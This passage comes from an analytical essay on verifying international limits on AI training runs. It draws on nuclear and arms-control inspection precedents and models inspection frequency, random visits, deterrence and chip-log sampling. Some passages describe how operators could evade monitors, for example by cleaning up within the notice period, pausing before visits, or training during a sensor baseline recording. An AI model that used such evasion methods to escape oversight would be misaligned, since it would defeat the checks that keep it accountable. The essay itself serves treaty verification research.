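The notice period that matters runs until inspectors reach the equipment, which can be long after they reach the country. At Kalaye Electric, five months passed between their first visit and the first samples. A treaty can treat delay itself as a violation. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear non-proliferation already works on a similar presumption, and that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation. Such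 a rule penalizes stalling, but perhaps not soon enough. The IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations three years after inspectors first got into Dair Alzour, and many of the runs described above take less than a month.

### Shorter notice or lasting evidence

The exposure window disappears only if the operator can remove all the evidence within the notice period. An agreement can prevent this by making the notice period shorter than the time cleanup takes, or by ensuring that there is some evidence the operator cannot remove.

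Shorter notice needs little new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates periodic and surprise inspections as usable now, though labor-intensive. But the inspectorate controls only the notice period, N, and not the cleanup time, E. A violator will practice its cleanup and try to speed it up, and inspectors will see only the cleanups that were too slow. If E is a few hours, even MIRI's suggested standard of reaching a cluster within 12 hours of landing would be too slow. Existing arms-control treaties were negotiated for missiles, chemicals and nuclear material, so their notice periods are no guide to what a data center would need.

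If the operator cannot erase the evidence of a run, neither advance notice of a visit nor pausing the run helps to hide it. The interval between visits then determines only how late the inspectorate finds out. With visits every 90 days, the inspectorate would learn of a run within 90 days of the run's end, plus the time for analysis, as long as the records went back that far. The condition for stopping a run, I + R < T, still applies unless the evidence reaches the inspectorate between visits. *How to Catch a GPU* makes a related distinction between checks on chip activity, which detect forbidden work as it happens, and audits of declared runs, which detect false declarations afterwards.

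Several kinds of evidence could outlast a cleanup. Chips could keep protected logs of their own activity. Devices attached to the network could record the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center and the outside world. Sensors could measure power use, and sealed cameras could show whether anyone moved equipment. Customers don't control their cloud provider's bills and allocation logs, though a government might. Inspectors can interview employees about what they did or offer protection to whistleblowers. Foreign intelligence agencies may have evidence that the operator does not know about.

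A treaty could rely on some of these methods much sooner than others. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programs could provide some assurance with little preparation, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Baker's team expects states to be able to get around chip features and external devices until research on them makes substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly consider rules on data center computation unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

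Recent work on sensors is promising and also shows how an operator might interfere with such evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured the electric current going into a chip, fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work, and used the model to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time segments that contained forbidden training, even when the researchers disguised the training in five different ways. When they alternated hidden training with inference, the model detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

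The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips with separate sensors would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so a large site would need some way to combine or filter them. The method also relies on the inspectorate first making a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor can classify later training as normal and raise no alarm.

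## How arms-control treaties have set inspection intervals

The IAEA's rule for inspection intervals is based on its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given nuclear material into bomb parts. It aims to detect any diversion of the material within about that time. Other arms-control treaties provide for a negotiated number of inspections a year, or for inspectors stationed permanently at a site. The IAEA's rule is the most useful model for AI training, but it works much better for detecting missing material than misused equipment.

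### The IAEA's timeliness rule

The IAEA bases its planning on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state could make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, contained in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235.

The IAEA then estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The estimate assumes that the state already has the facilities, has tested the processes and has built the rest of the bomb. It excludes the time needed for transport and final assembly. The agency's 2001 safeguards glossary lists these conversion times and its timeliness goals, which are the longest delays the agency accepts between a diversion and its detection.

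| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals determine how often inspectors check a site. If a store holds a significant quantity of fresh highly enriched uranium, they have to verify the stock about once a month. Irradiated fuel is highly radioactive and takes longer to process, so a check every three months is enough.

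For the most dangerous materials, the IAEA's goals for detecting a diversion allow more time than a state would need to convert the material into weapon parts. A state that diverted highly enriched uranium metal just after a monthly check could turn it into finished parts within 10 days, almost three weeks before the inspectors returned. The IAEA may accept even longer delays in detection in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

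The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the same conversion times but describes a more flexible way of planning. The agency now works out the steps a particular state would have to take to obtain enough material for a bomb, estimates the time available to detect each step, and plans its inspections accordingly.

### Unannounced visits to centrifuge plants

Uranium enrichment plants are the closest precedent for data centers, because the same machines can do permitted and forbidden work. A single centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so operators connect many with pipes to form a cascade. Fuel for most power stations needs 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons typically need about 90 percent. An operator could reach the higher level by connecting cascades one after another or by feeding the product through the same machines again, and then put the pipes back before the inspectors'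 next visit.

The time this would take follows from the same kind of division as a training run's duration. Plants measure their work in separative work units (SWU), which correspond to FLOP in training. Albright (1997), in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, describes an Iraqi plan for 1,000 centrifuges that would make 10 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Iraq expected about 2 SWU a year from each machine, according to the longer copy of the report on exportcontrols.info, so a kilogram would take about 200 SWU. A significant quantity, about 27 kilograms at 93 percent enrichment, would take 5,400 SWU. A section of a large commercial plant with a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year could do that work in

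5,400 / 500,000 × 365 ≈ 4 days

The operator would also need time to change the pipes and to let the gas work its way through the cascades.

In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors were at first told they could not enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. From outside, they could not rule out diversion or higher enrichment. The dispute led to the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, in which the IAEA and the European inspectorate Euratom negotiated an inspection approach with the United States, Japan, Australia and the three countries that own the enrichment company Urenco.

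The project settled on 4 to 12 unannounced visits a year to the cascade halls, depending on the plant. Operators must admit inspectors within two hours. The visits are one to three months apart on average, far longer than the four days of enrichment in the example, so inspectors cannot count on arriving during production. They rely on the operator being unable to restore the pipes in two hours, and on uranium particles that remain after a cleanup.

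Two hours would be a much weaker standard at a data center, where an operator could stop a run and erase its checkpoints within minutes.

The interval also has to shrink as a plant's output grows. The IAEA expected Iran's Fordow plant to go from producing 5–7 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium a month to at least 35 (Murphy, 2024, *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*). A significant quantity at that enrichment is about 42 kilograms, so the time needed to produce one would fall from six to eight months to about 36 days. Iran agreed to more frequent and more intensive inspections.

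### The dispute over Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Twelve days later Roger Richter, who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, told a US Senate committee that Iraq could have used the reactor to make plutonium in secret between inspections.

A reactor turns some of the uranium placed in or around its core into plutonium. In Richter's scenario, Iraq would load undeclared uranium after the inspectors left and remove it before they returned. Richter testified that inspectors visited three times a year, about four months apart, with two to three weeks' notice (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Israeli Air Strike*, 1981). Iraq could remove the extra uranium within days, and no cameras recorded what happened between visits. Richter estimated that Iraq could make up to 8 kilograms of plutonium,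 one significant quantity, in each interval.

Iraq would have at least two weeks' notice of each inspection and would need only days to clean up, so inspectors would find a normal reactor however often they came. Iraq could also spread production over several inspection intervals by removing the uranium before each visit, much as a developer could pause a training run at a checkpoint.

The hearing record includes a reply headed "IAEA comments", apparently written by US officials and shown to the agency. The reply disputes that Iraq's agreement limited the IAEA to three visits. The agreement allowed up to 50 person-days of inspection a year at each of the two French-supplied reactors, including some unannounced inspections. The officials conceded that a staff shortage had kept inspections below the desirable level.

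In *Safeguards and Tamuz*, Gruemm, the IAEA's head of safeguards, wrote that the agency had chosen two to three visits a year because Iraq had only about 12 kilograms of highly enriched fuel from France, less than half a significant quantity. Once more than a significant quantity of fresh fuel was on site, inspectors would have come every two weeks. After the reactor had made the fuel highly radioactive, they might have come less often, with cameras covering the time between visits.

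Gruemm also argued that the production Richter described would be conspicuous. Iraq would have had to place 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel and surround the core with more. It would also have used several cores' worth of fuel a year, all of it from France. Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, said such an effort "would be detected with very high probability", according to Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated?*.

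The two sides also disagreed about how much plutonium the reactor could make. The Iraqi, French and Israeli estimates below come from Albright. The last column shows the time needed to make 8 kilograms.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium a year | Time for 8 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| Unofficial French estimates | About 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli estimates | About 8 kg | 1 year |
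| Gruemm | 8–16 kg | 6–12 months |
| Richter, in oral testimony | 24 kg | 4 months |

The reactor would produce a bomb's worth of plutonium within a single four-month inspection interval only at Richter's rate, and Richter's written statement gave a lower figure of 17 to 21 kilograms a year. But even at the lower rates, removing material before each visit would eventually yield enough for a bomb. The most important question was whether inspectors or cameras would detect the changes to the reactor, but Israel destroyed it before anyone could test this.

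Gruemm pointed out that Richter had never been to Iraq. Still, the dates of the visits support the complaint about long gaps. Inspectors came on 28–29 June 1980 and did not return until 18–19 January 1981, more than six months later. Iraq was at war, an air attack had hit the site in September, and the inspectors worked at night, partly by flashlight.

Ten years later, it turned out that Iraq had used the method at another reactor under IAEA inspection. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) reports that Iraq had secretly made uranium fuel, irradiated it in its Soviet-supplied IRT-5000 reactor and extracted plutonium. The copy of Albright's report on exportcontrols.info puts the amount at 2.7 grams, about a three-thousandth of a significant quantity. So Richter was right that inspectors could miss undeclared uranium in a reactor they visited, but this laboratory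 experiment is weak evidence of whether they would have missed the production of enough plutonium for a bomb.

### Iraq's crash program

In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to make a bomb from research-reactor fuel that the IAEA had been inspecting for years. The fuel held 39.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, including about 33 kilograms of uranium-235, or 1.3 significant quantities. General Hussein Kamel, who ran the program, set a six-month deadline. Officials disclosed the effort only in 1995, after Kamel defected. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* (1995) gives a slightly later target of April 1991.

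Iraq planned around the inspection schedule. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, it intended to divert the fuel after the IAEA's routine visit in November 1990. In the meantime it refitted a laboratory to dissolve the fuel and recover the uranium. Inspectors could not detect the plan by counting fuel in November, because all the fuel was still there.

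The laboratory was ready just before 17 January 1991, when the allied bombing campaign began and destroyed it. By then the Iraqis had cut the ends off one fuel element but had extracted no uranium. They had planned to process one element a day, starting with the 107 that were fresh or only lightly irradiated, which contained about 22 kilograms of uranium-235. Another 68 elements were highly irradiated.

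Suppose the bombing had not happened and processing had begun on 17 January. The dates below assume that the IAEA's last visit was in mid-November.

| Time between visits | Next visit | Elements processed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Mid-December | 0 |
| 3 months | Mid-February | About 30 |
| 6 months | Mid-May | About 120 |

Inspectors visiting every three months would have found fuel missing while Iraq still had most of the work ahead of it. If they had visited only every six months, Iraq could first have processed all the easier fuel, which held nearly a significant quantity. An inspector quoted by Albright thought the first step could have gone faster than one element a day, which would make the longer interval even riskier.

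Iraq would also have needed time to finish the weapon. Inspectors estimated that it could have had a nuclear explosive by the middle or end of 1991, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* cites an Iraqi estimate of no earlier than the end of 1992. The IAEA's assumption that a state has everything ready except the material was therefore too pessimistic for Iraq. The time needed to finish the weapon would have left months between a likely detection and a finished bomb.

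Detection might not have stopped the program, since Iraq was already under UN sanctions and facing a war. Iraq could have refused the next inspection, and the IAEA would have treated the refusal as a possible sign of diversion. Gruemm had raised this problem after Osirak, quoting the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman's point that a state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice. Under an AI treaty with a similar clause, a state could lawfully prepare a training run, withdraw, and start it the day its obligations ended.

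Inspectors had much wider powers in Iraq after the war. In June 1991 they arrived at two sites, Abu Ghraib and Falluja, with too little notice for Iraq to finish clearing them. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out and defied their orders by removing equipment, but the inspectors photographed it. The photographs strengthened their suspicion of a secret enrichment program, and Iraq admitted to one on 7 July.

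A team based in Baghdad later continued the inspections. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) counts more than 300 monitoring inspections in the year to August 1996, most of them unannounced. Cameras sent pictures from Iraqi facilities to Baghdad and, by satellite, to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. Guards at an army camp still kept one team waiting at the gate for about two hours. Albright considers this the most stringent nuclear inspection program ever conducted, but it could not be relied on to find small laboratory experiments or single centrifuges.

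### Quotas, challenge inspections and resident inspectors

New START, the 2010 treaty on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year in the other country, with at least 32 hours' notice. The quota covered the whole country, so a particular base might go a year without a visit. These gaps were acceptable because inspectors mainly checked declared numbers of missiles and warheads. Neither side could build or hide a large missile force in 32 hours, and both used satellites to watch the other's bases between visits.

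Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The inspectorate gives at least 12 hours' notice before its team reaches the country, and the host can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. The operator may therefore have five days in all, which would be more than enough if cleaning up a data center took three. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime, which helps when the evidence is a tank of chemicals but would not help much if it were a model checkpoint.

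The IAEA has quicker access in the many states that have accepted the Additional Protocol on top of their basic inspection agreements. It can ask to visit a location at 24 hours' notice to check for undeclared material or activities, or at as little as two hours' notice if its inspectors are already at the site.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 provided for continuous monitoring at two factories, rather than inspections at intervals. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory legally made a long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. Occasional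 inspections could not have shown which missiles had left the factory between visits.

| Arrangement | Visits | Notice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA timeliness goals | Every 1, 3 or 12 months, by material | Usually given | Detect missing material |
| Osirak, 1980–81 | 2–3 a year | 2–3 weeks, according to Richter | Verify declared fuel |
| Hexapartite project | 4–12 a year per plant | None; entry within 2 hours | Detect forbidden enrichment |
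| Additional Protocol | No fixed number | 24 hours, or 2 hours during another visit | Look for undeclared activity |
| Monitoring in Iraq, 1995–96 | Over 300 a year in the country | Mostly none | Detect a revived weapons program |
| New START | Up to 18 a year per country | 32 hours before arrival | Check declared missiles and warheads |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | On request | 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours | Investigate a suspected violation |
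| INF Treaty, Votkinsk | Continuous for 13 years | None | Check what leaves the factory |

The negotiated figures are weak evidence of how many visits a treaty needs. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements on the strength of their verification, using features such as depth of access and whether inspections are automatic. The INF Treaty, New START and its predecessor START I scored highest, at 54 to 59 out of 100. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, although it covers weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores largely to politics, because Washington and Moscow were equally motivated and able to demand strict checks from each other.

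Several of these arrangements no longer operate. INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the treaty ended in 2019. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Monitoring in Iraq ended in December 1998, when the inspectors left. The IAEA lost access to North Korea in April 2009. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, including Fordow. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's wider inspection system remain in force.

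### Applying the precedents to training runs

An AI inspectorate could adopt the IAEA's basic method by setting each site's interval according to how quickly its chips could reach the compute threshold. A site with 1,000 H100s, which needs 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, would get roughly monthly visits, as sites with fresh highly enriched uranium do. A site with 10,000 H100s would need a visit every three days. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, monthly visits would be enough at a site with 100,000 H100s. The IAEA's plans for Osirak are a good model because they based the frequency of visits on how much fuel was on site.

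The analogy is weaker for what a late inspection can find. If Iraq had dissolved its reactor fuel, inspectors could have discovered the loss months later by counting what was left. A training run uses up no chips, so a later count would find none missing. Osirak and the centrifuge plants are closer precedents than fuel diversion, because there too the violator would misuse equipment and then restore it. At such sites the IAEA used, or planned to use, cameras, unannounced entry or physical traces as well as the interval between inspections.

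Andersson Sundén and colleagues see dual use as a more fundamental difference, because sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. They are right about sarin, but centrifuge plants make fuel for power stations, and the Votkinsk factory made lawful missiles. Those sites had a physical product that inspectors could test or measure. An inspector at the gate of a data center would be of little use, because the operator can send a model out through a cable.

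Once the material is ready, a state still has to assemble a weapon, which gives nuclear inspectors some time, whereas a model is usable as soon as training ends. The IAEA accepts a month's delay in detection even when the material can be converted in ten days. An AI inspectorate that copied this practice would usually find out about a training run too late to stop it.

The IAEA's conversion times are the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries. For AI, the equivalent time at the largest site may fall almost tenfold in a year. An interval fixed in days would soon be out of date, so a treaty would have to specify how to calculate the interval and require a new calculation whenever a site added chips or the compute threshold changed.

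## Random visits and chip sampling

If inspectors choose their dates at random, an operator cannot time a forbidden run to fall between two visits. The chance of catching the run depends on how long it stays visible. For a 90 percent chance of catching a run visible for only three days, inspectors would need to make about three visits every four days. If chips logged their own activity, inspectors could instead find a run weeks after it ended by checking a small random sample of chips, but no AI chips are known to keep such logs.

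### Dates that an operator cannot predict

With a fixed schedule, the longest safe period for a run begins when the inspectors leave. Picking a random day in each quarter does not solve this problem. If the inspectors come on day 10, the operator knows they will not return for at least 80 days. A fixed annual quota has a similar weakness, because once inspectors have used up the quota, the operator is safe for the rest of the year.

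To remove these safe periods, visits have to be memoryless, meaning the chance of a visit tomorrow is the same however long ago the last one was. For an average of one visit every 90 days, the inspectorate could draw lots each morning and give every site a 1 in 90 chance. The day after a visit would be no safer than any other day, so a violator would gain nothing by waiting for a visit to pass.

Memoryless visits leave some long gaps. If the average interval is 90 days, about 5 percent of intervals are longer than 270 days. A violator cannot know in advance which intervals will be long, but with luck could finish several runs during one. The inspectorate could also promise to visit each site at least once every, say, 180 days. Operators could predict the visits this rule required, but the other visits would still be random.

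A small staff could come close to memoryless timing. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a program that schedules five inspectors so that each unit gets a visit every five days on average. The program rejects any plan whose intervals differ detectably from an exponential distribution, the pattern that memoryless visits produce. Real inspectorates may already come close to this pattern. Stafford (2013), in *How predictable are environmental compliance inspections?*, fitted several statistical models to the dates of inspections at US hazardous-waste facilities, and the exponential model best balanced simplicity and explanatory power.

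More visits can help violators if the dates are predictable. In a field experiment on illegal sales of hake, inspectors varied how often and how predictably they visited markets. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports that vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. Those visits gave vendors the most chances to learn the schedule.

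Random inspections also have to include nights and weekends. A site with 100,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so if inspectors came only during office hours, the site could do the run overnight with no risk of an inspection. In *Inspection Games over Time*, a review of mathematical models of inspection, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out that inspectors may not get access at 2:17 a.m. on a Sunday. They also cite a study that found random inspections at nuclear sites attractive in theory but hard to carry out and a burden on operators.

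### The chance of catching a run

Let m be the average number of days between visits to a site, and W the exposure window in days. If the inspectorate draws lots once a day, the chance of no visit on a given day is 1 − 1/m. The chance of no visit during the whole window is (1 − 1/m)^W. With more frequent draws, each with a smaller chance of a visit, this approaches e^(−W/m). The chance of at least one visit in the window is therefore

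P = 1 − e^(−W/m)

As before, W is the run time plus the cleanup time minus the notice (T + E − N), or zero if the operator can finish cleaning up within the notice period. If W is zero, P is also zero, so random dates cannot make up for too much notice.

For a 90 percent chance of detection, e^(−W/m) must equal 0.1, so m = W / 2.3, or about 840/W visits a year. The examples in the table assume 40 percent utilization and a notice period only slightly shorter than the cleanup time, so the window is about as long as the run.

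| Exposure window | Example of a run | Average interval for 90% | Visits a year for 90% | Visits a year for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10²⁴ FLOP on 325 H100s | 39 days | 9 | 3 |
| 30 days | 10²⁶ FLOP on 96,000 H100s | 13 days | 28 | 8 |
| 10 days | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Colossus 2 | 4.3 days | 84 | 25 |
| 3 days | 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 1.3 days | 280 | 84 |

These figures are for a single site. Nine visits a year is within the IAEA's range for enrichment plants, but 280 would amount to stationing inspectors at the site.

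Random visits are better than scheduled ones at catching short training runs, but can be worse at catching long ones. A visit exactly every 90 days is certain to fall within a 90-day run, whereas random visits at the same average rate have only a 63 percent chance of doing so. A violator can fit a 30-day run between scheduled visits, but random visits have a 28 percent chance of catching it. Scheduled visits lose their advantage for long runs if the operator can pause before each visit.

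An operator who breaks the rules repeatedly is more likely to be caught. With a 28 percent chance of detection per run, an operator who did five 30-day runs would have an 81 percent chance of being caught at least once.

A small quota spread over many sites achieves very little. Suppose a treaty allowed 18 visits a year, as New START did, and inspectors distributed them at random over 100 sites. Each site would get a visit every 2,028 days on average, or about once in five and a half years. The chance of catching a run with a 90-day window at one of the sites would be

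1 − e^(−90 / 2,028) ≈ 4 percent

Concentrating all 18 visits on the ten largest sites would raise the chance to 36 percent for a run at one of those sites but would leave the other 90 unchecked.

### When inspectors can miss the run

The formula assumes that any visit within the window finds the run. In reality, inspectors might see thousands of busy chips and accept the operator's explanation. If each visit has an independent chance q of recognizing the run, the formula becomes

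P = 1 − e^(−qW/m)

The number of visits needed is proportional to 1/q, where q is the probability that inspectors recognize the run during a visit. For a 30-day window and 90 percent detection, inspectors need 28 visits a year if they always recognize the run, 56 if they recognize it half the time, and 140 if they recognize it one time in five.

If the chance of recognition changes from day to day, the sum of the daily chances replaces qW. For example, if inspectors have a 50 percent chance of recognizing the run on each of its 30 days and a 20 percent chance on each of two days of cleanup, the sum is 15.4, so they would need about 55 visits a year.

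Extra visits help much less if inspectors keep making the same mistake. An operator's disguise might either work every time or fail every time. If q is the chance that it fails, then

P = q × (1 − e^(−W/m))

and P can never be higher than q. With a 30-day window and q at 50 percent, 28 visits a year would give a 45 percent chance of detection, compared with 68 percent if the visits were independent. Doubling the visits to 56 would raise the 68 percent to 90 but the 45 percent only to just under 50. In this situation an inspectorate should spend its money on better methods of examination before it pays for more visits.

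### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied the timing of inspections since the early 1960s as a game in which the inspector and the operator each try to anticipate the other. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) contains one of the main results. In its model, the inspector can make a fixed number of visits that the operator does not notice, and a thorough inspection at the end of the period is certain to find any violation. The operator starts a violation at some point and wants it to go undetected for as long as possible.

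With one hidden visit a year, the inspector's best method is to draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and visit when a fraction 1 − e^(−U) of the year has passed. If U is 0.5, the visit is on day 144. The visit is never after day 231, because the final inspection will soon find any violation that starts later. The operator's best response is to start a violation on the first day with 37 percent probability, and otherwise on a random day up to day 231. With several visits, a single random number still determines all the dates, and each visit has its own part of the year.

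If the operator instead notices each visit and can react to it, the inspector does best with evenly spaced visits. The table shows the average length of a violation in the two cases, when both sides play as well as they can.

| Visits between annual inspections | Hidden visits | Visible visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 days | 183 days |
| 2 | 78 days | 122 days |
| 3 | 55 days | 91 days |

When there are many visits, hidden visits cut the average to about half of what it is with visible visits. Inspectors cannot walk into a data center unnoticed, but they might be able to read instruments remotely without the operator knowing when.

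Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that if visits are visible, the inspectorate need not randomize them and can publish the schedule. In their models, though, a violation continues until inspectors find it, whereas a training run can end and leave nothing to find. A published schedule would be good enough for reading chip logs that the operator cannot erase, but not for visits that depend on catching a run in progress.

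*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extends Diamond's model to a single visit that can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. By its formula, a 50 percent chance of missing a violation increases the average time to detection from 37 to 61 percent of the period. A 10 percent chance of a false alarm, with no missed violations, increases it only to 38 percent. False alarms increase it because they reveal that the hidden visit has taken place, so the operator can start a violation at once.

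Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish these games, in which the inspector tries to shorten the delay, from games with a "critical time" by which the inspector must detect a violation. Games with a critical time better model a treaty meant to stop forbidden runs before they finish.

### How much detection is enough to deter

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines inspections as deterring an operator if breaking the rules has a lower expected payoff than following them. Inspections that are far from certain to catch a violation may therefore still deter it.

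Avenhaus and Canty analyzed deterrence in *Playing for time* (2005), where an operator decides after each visit whether to start a violation. In the solutions they found, the operator either certainly complies or certainly violates. Avenhaus and Krieger give the dividing line for the case without false alarms. If an operator gains d for each day that a violation goes undetected and loses b when inspectors find it, the operator complies when the average time to detection is shorter than b/d. For k visible visits in a period of t days, each of which misses a violation with probability β, this condition is

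t / (1 + k × (1 − β)) < b / d

Suppose the penalty cancels out the gain from 100 days of undetected violation. If inspectors never miss a violation, three visits a year are enough, because they find it after 91 days on average. If they miss it on half their visits, they need six a year.

False alarms can undermine deterrence because they also hurt operators who comply. In a numerical example from the review, each visit misses a violation 80 percent of the time. By the formula above, 23 visits would deter the operator if there were no false alarms, but no number of visits would be enough if each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

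In the case of a training run, most of the gain comes from the finished model rather than from each day of undetected training. Let G be the value of the model to the operator and B the penalty for a detected violation. If detection always stops the operator from getting the model, the operator complies when P × B is larger than (1 − P) × G, which means

P > G / (G + B)

If the operator keeps the model even when inspectors detect the run, P has to be higher than G/B. The table applies this condition to a 30-day window.

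| Penalty compared with the model's value | P needed if the operator loses the model | Visits a year | P needed if the operator keeps the model | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 90% | 28 | Impossible | – |
| Equal | 50% | 8 | Impossible | – |
| 3 times | 25% | 3.5 | 33% | 5 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.3 | 11% | 1.4 |

A company that could lose its license and its customers might comply even if inspectors came only a few times a year. Even certain detection would not deter a state that could keep the model after being caught, if no penalty outweighed the model's value to that state.

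### Chip logs that outlast the run

Shavit's design for verifying rules on training would allow inspectors to find a run after it had ended. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software, called firmware, briefly stops the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. The firmware also calculates a short fingerprint of this snapshot, called a hash, and saves it where the operator cannot change it.
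2. For every training run, the operator keeps a transcript that includes the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of all the chips the operator owns. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce a transcript of the training that led to those weights. Inspectors test the transcript by repeating short parts of the training on computers that both sides trust, and then check whether the run broke the rules.

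The snapshots have to happen at random times because an operator who knew when the next one was due could load harmless weights just before it. A chip usually holds only part of a large model, but even that part is practically unique to one training run.

Since the operator cannot erase the hashes, the number of chips inspectors check matters and the timing of their visits does not. The operator could also send the selected chips to a neutral place for examination, which would keep foreign inspectors out of the data center.

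### How many chips to check

Shavit calculates s, the number of chips that inspectors need to check in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x)] × (Tₘ / T)

where

x = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the desired chance of detection.
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days, which is also the longest acceptable delay between the end of a run and its detection.
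- T is the length of the run in days.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip performs in a day.
- C is the number of chips the operator owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

The run needs H / (a × T) chips. Dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The expression 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ) is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. Multiplying these two chances gives x, the chance that a randomly chosen chip contains evidence of the run.

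The chance that none of the s sampled chips contains evidence is (1 − x)^s. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the fraction with the two logarithms. The factor Tₘ / T accounts for runs that last several monitoring periods. Inspectors get several chances to catch these runs, so they can check fewer chips each time.

Shavit gives the example of a 30-day training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. The operator owns 100,000 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Inspectors monitor the chips for the same 30 days and want a 90 percent chance of detecting the run.

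- Chips needed for the run: 9.9 × 10²⁴ / (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 30) ≈ 3,820, or 3.8 percent of the stock
- Chance that a participating chip saved a snapshot: 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95 percent
- Chance that a random chip contains evidence: 0.038 × 0.95 ≈ 3.6 percent
- Chips to check every 30 days: ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.036) ≈ 62

This comes to about 760 chips a year. Shavit gives 771, which matches an approximation of the equation for small values of x. Either way, inspectors would check less than 1 percent of the stock each year. If all the chips were in one building, inspectors could do this in 12 visits.

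The speed in the example is about what MIRI assumes for a very efficient violator. At 40 percent utilization, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, so inspectors would have to check only about 295 a year.

### Runs just above the threshold

A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip saved it after the run passed the threshold. Before that, the operator could still have stopped and stayed within the rules. A run that stops just above the threshold produces hardly any incriminating snapshots, so Shavit's 90 percent guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold H, which contain at least H FLOP of clearly forbidden training.

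An inspectorate can make the guarantee apply at the threshold itself by setting H to half the threshold. In the example, it would then have to check about 1,530 chips a year. Shavit thinks missing a violation of less than twice the threshold may not matter much, because models improve slowly as compute increases.

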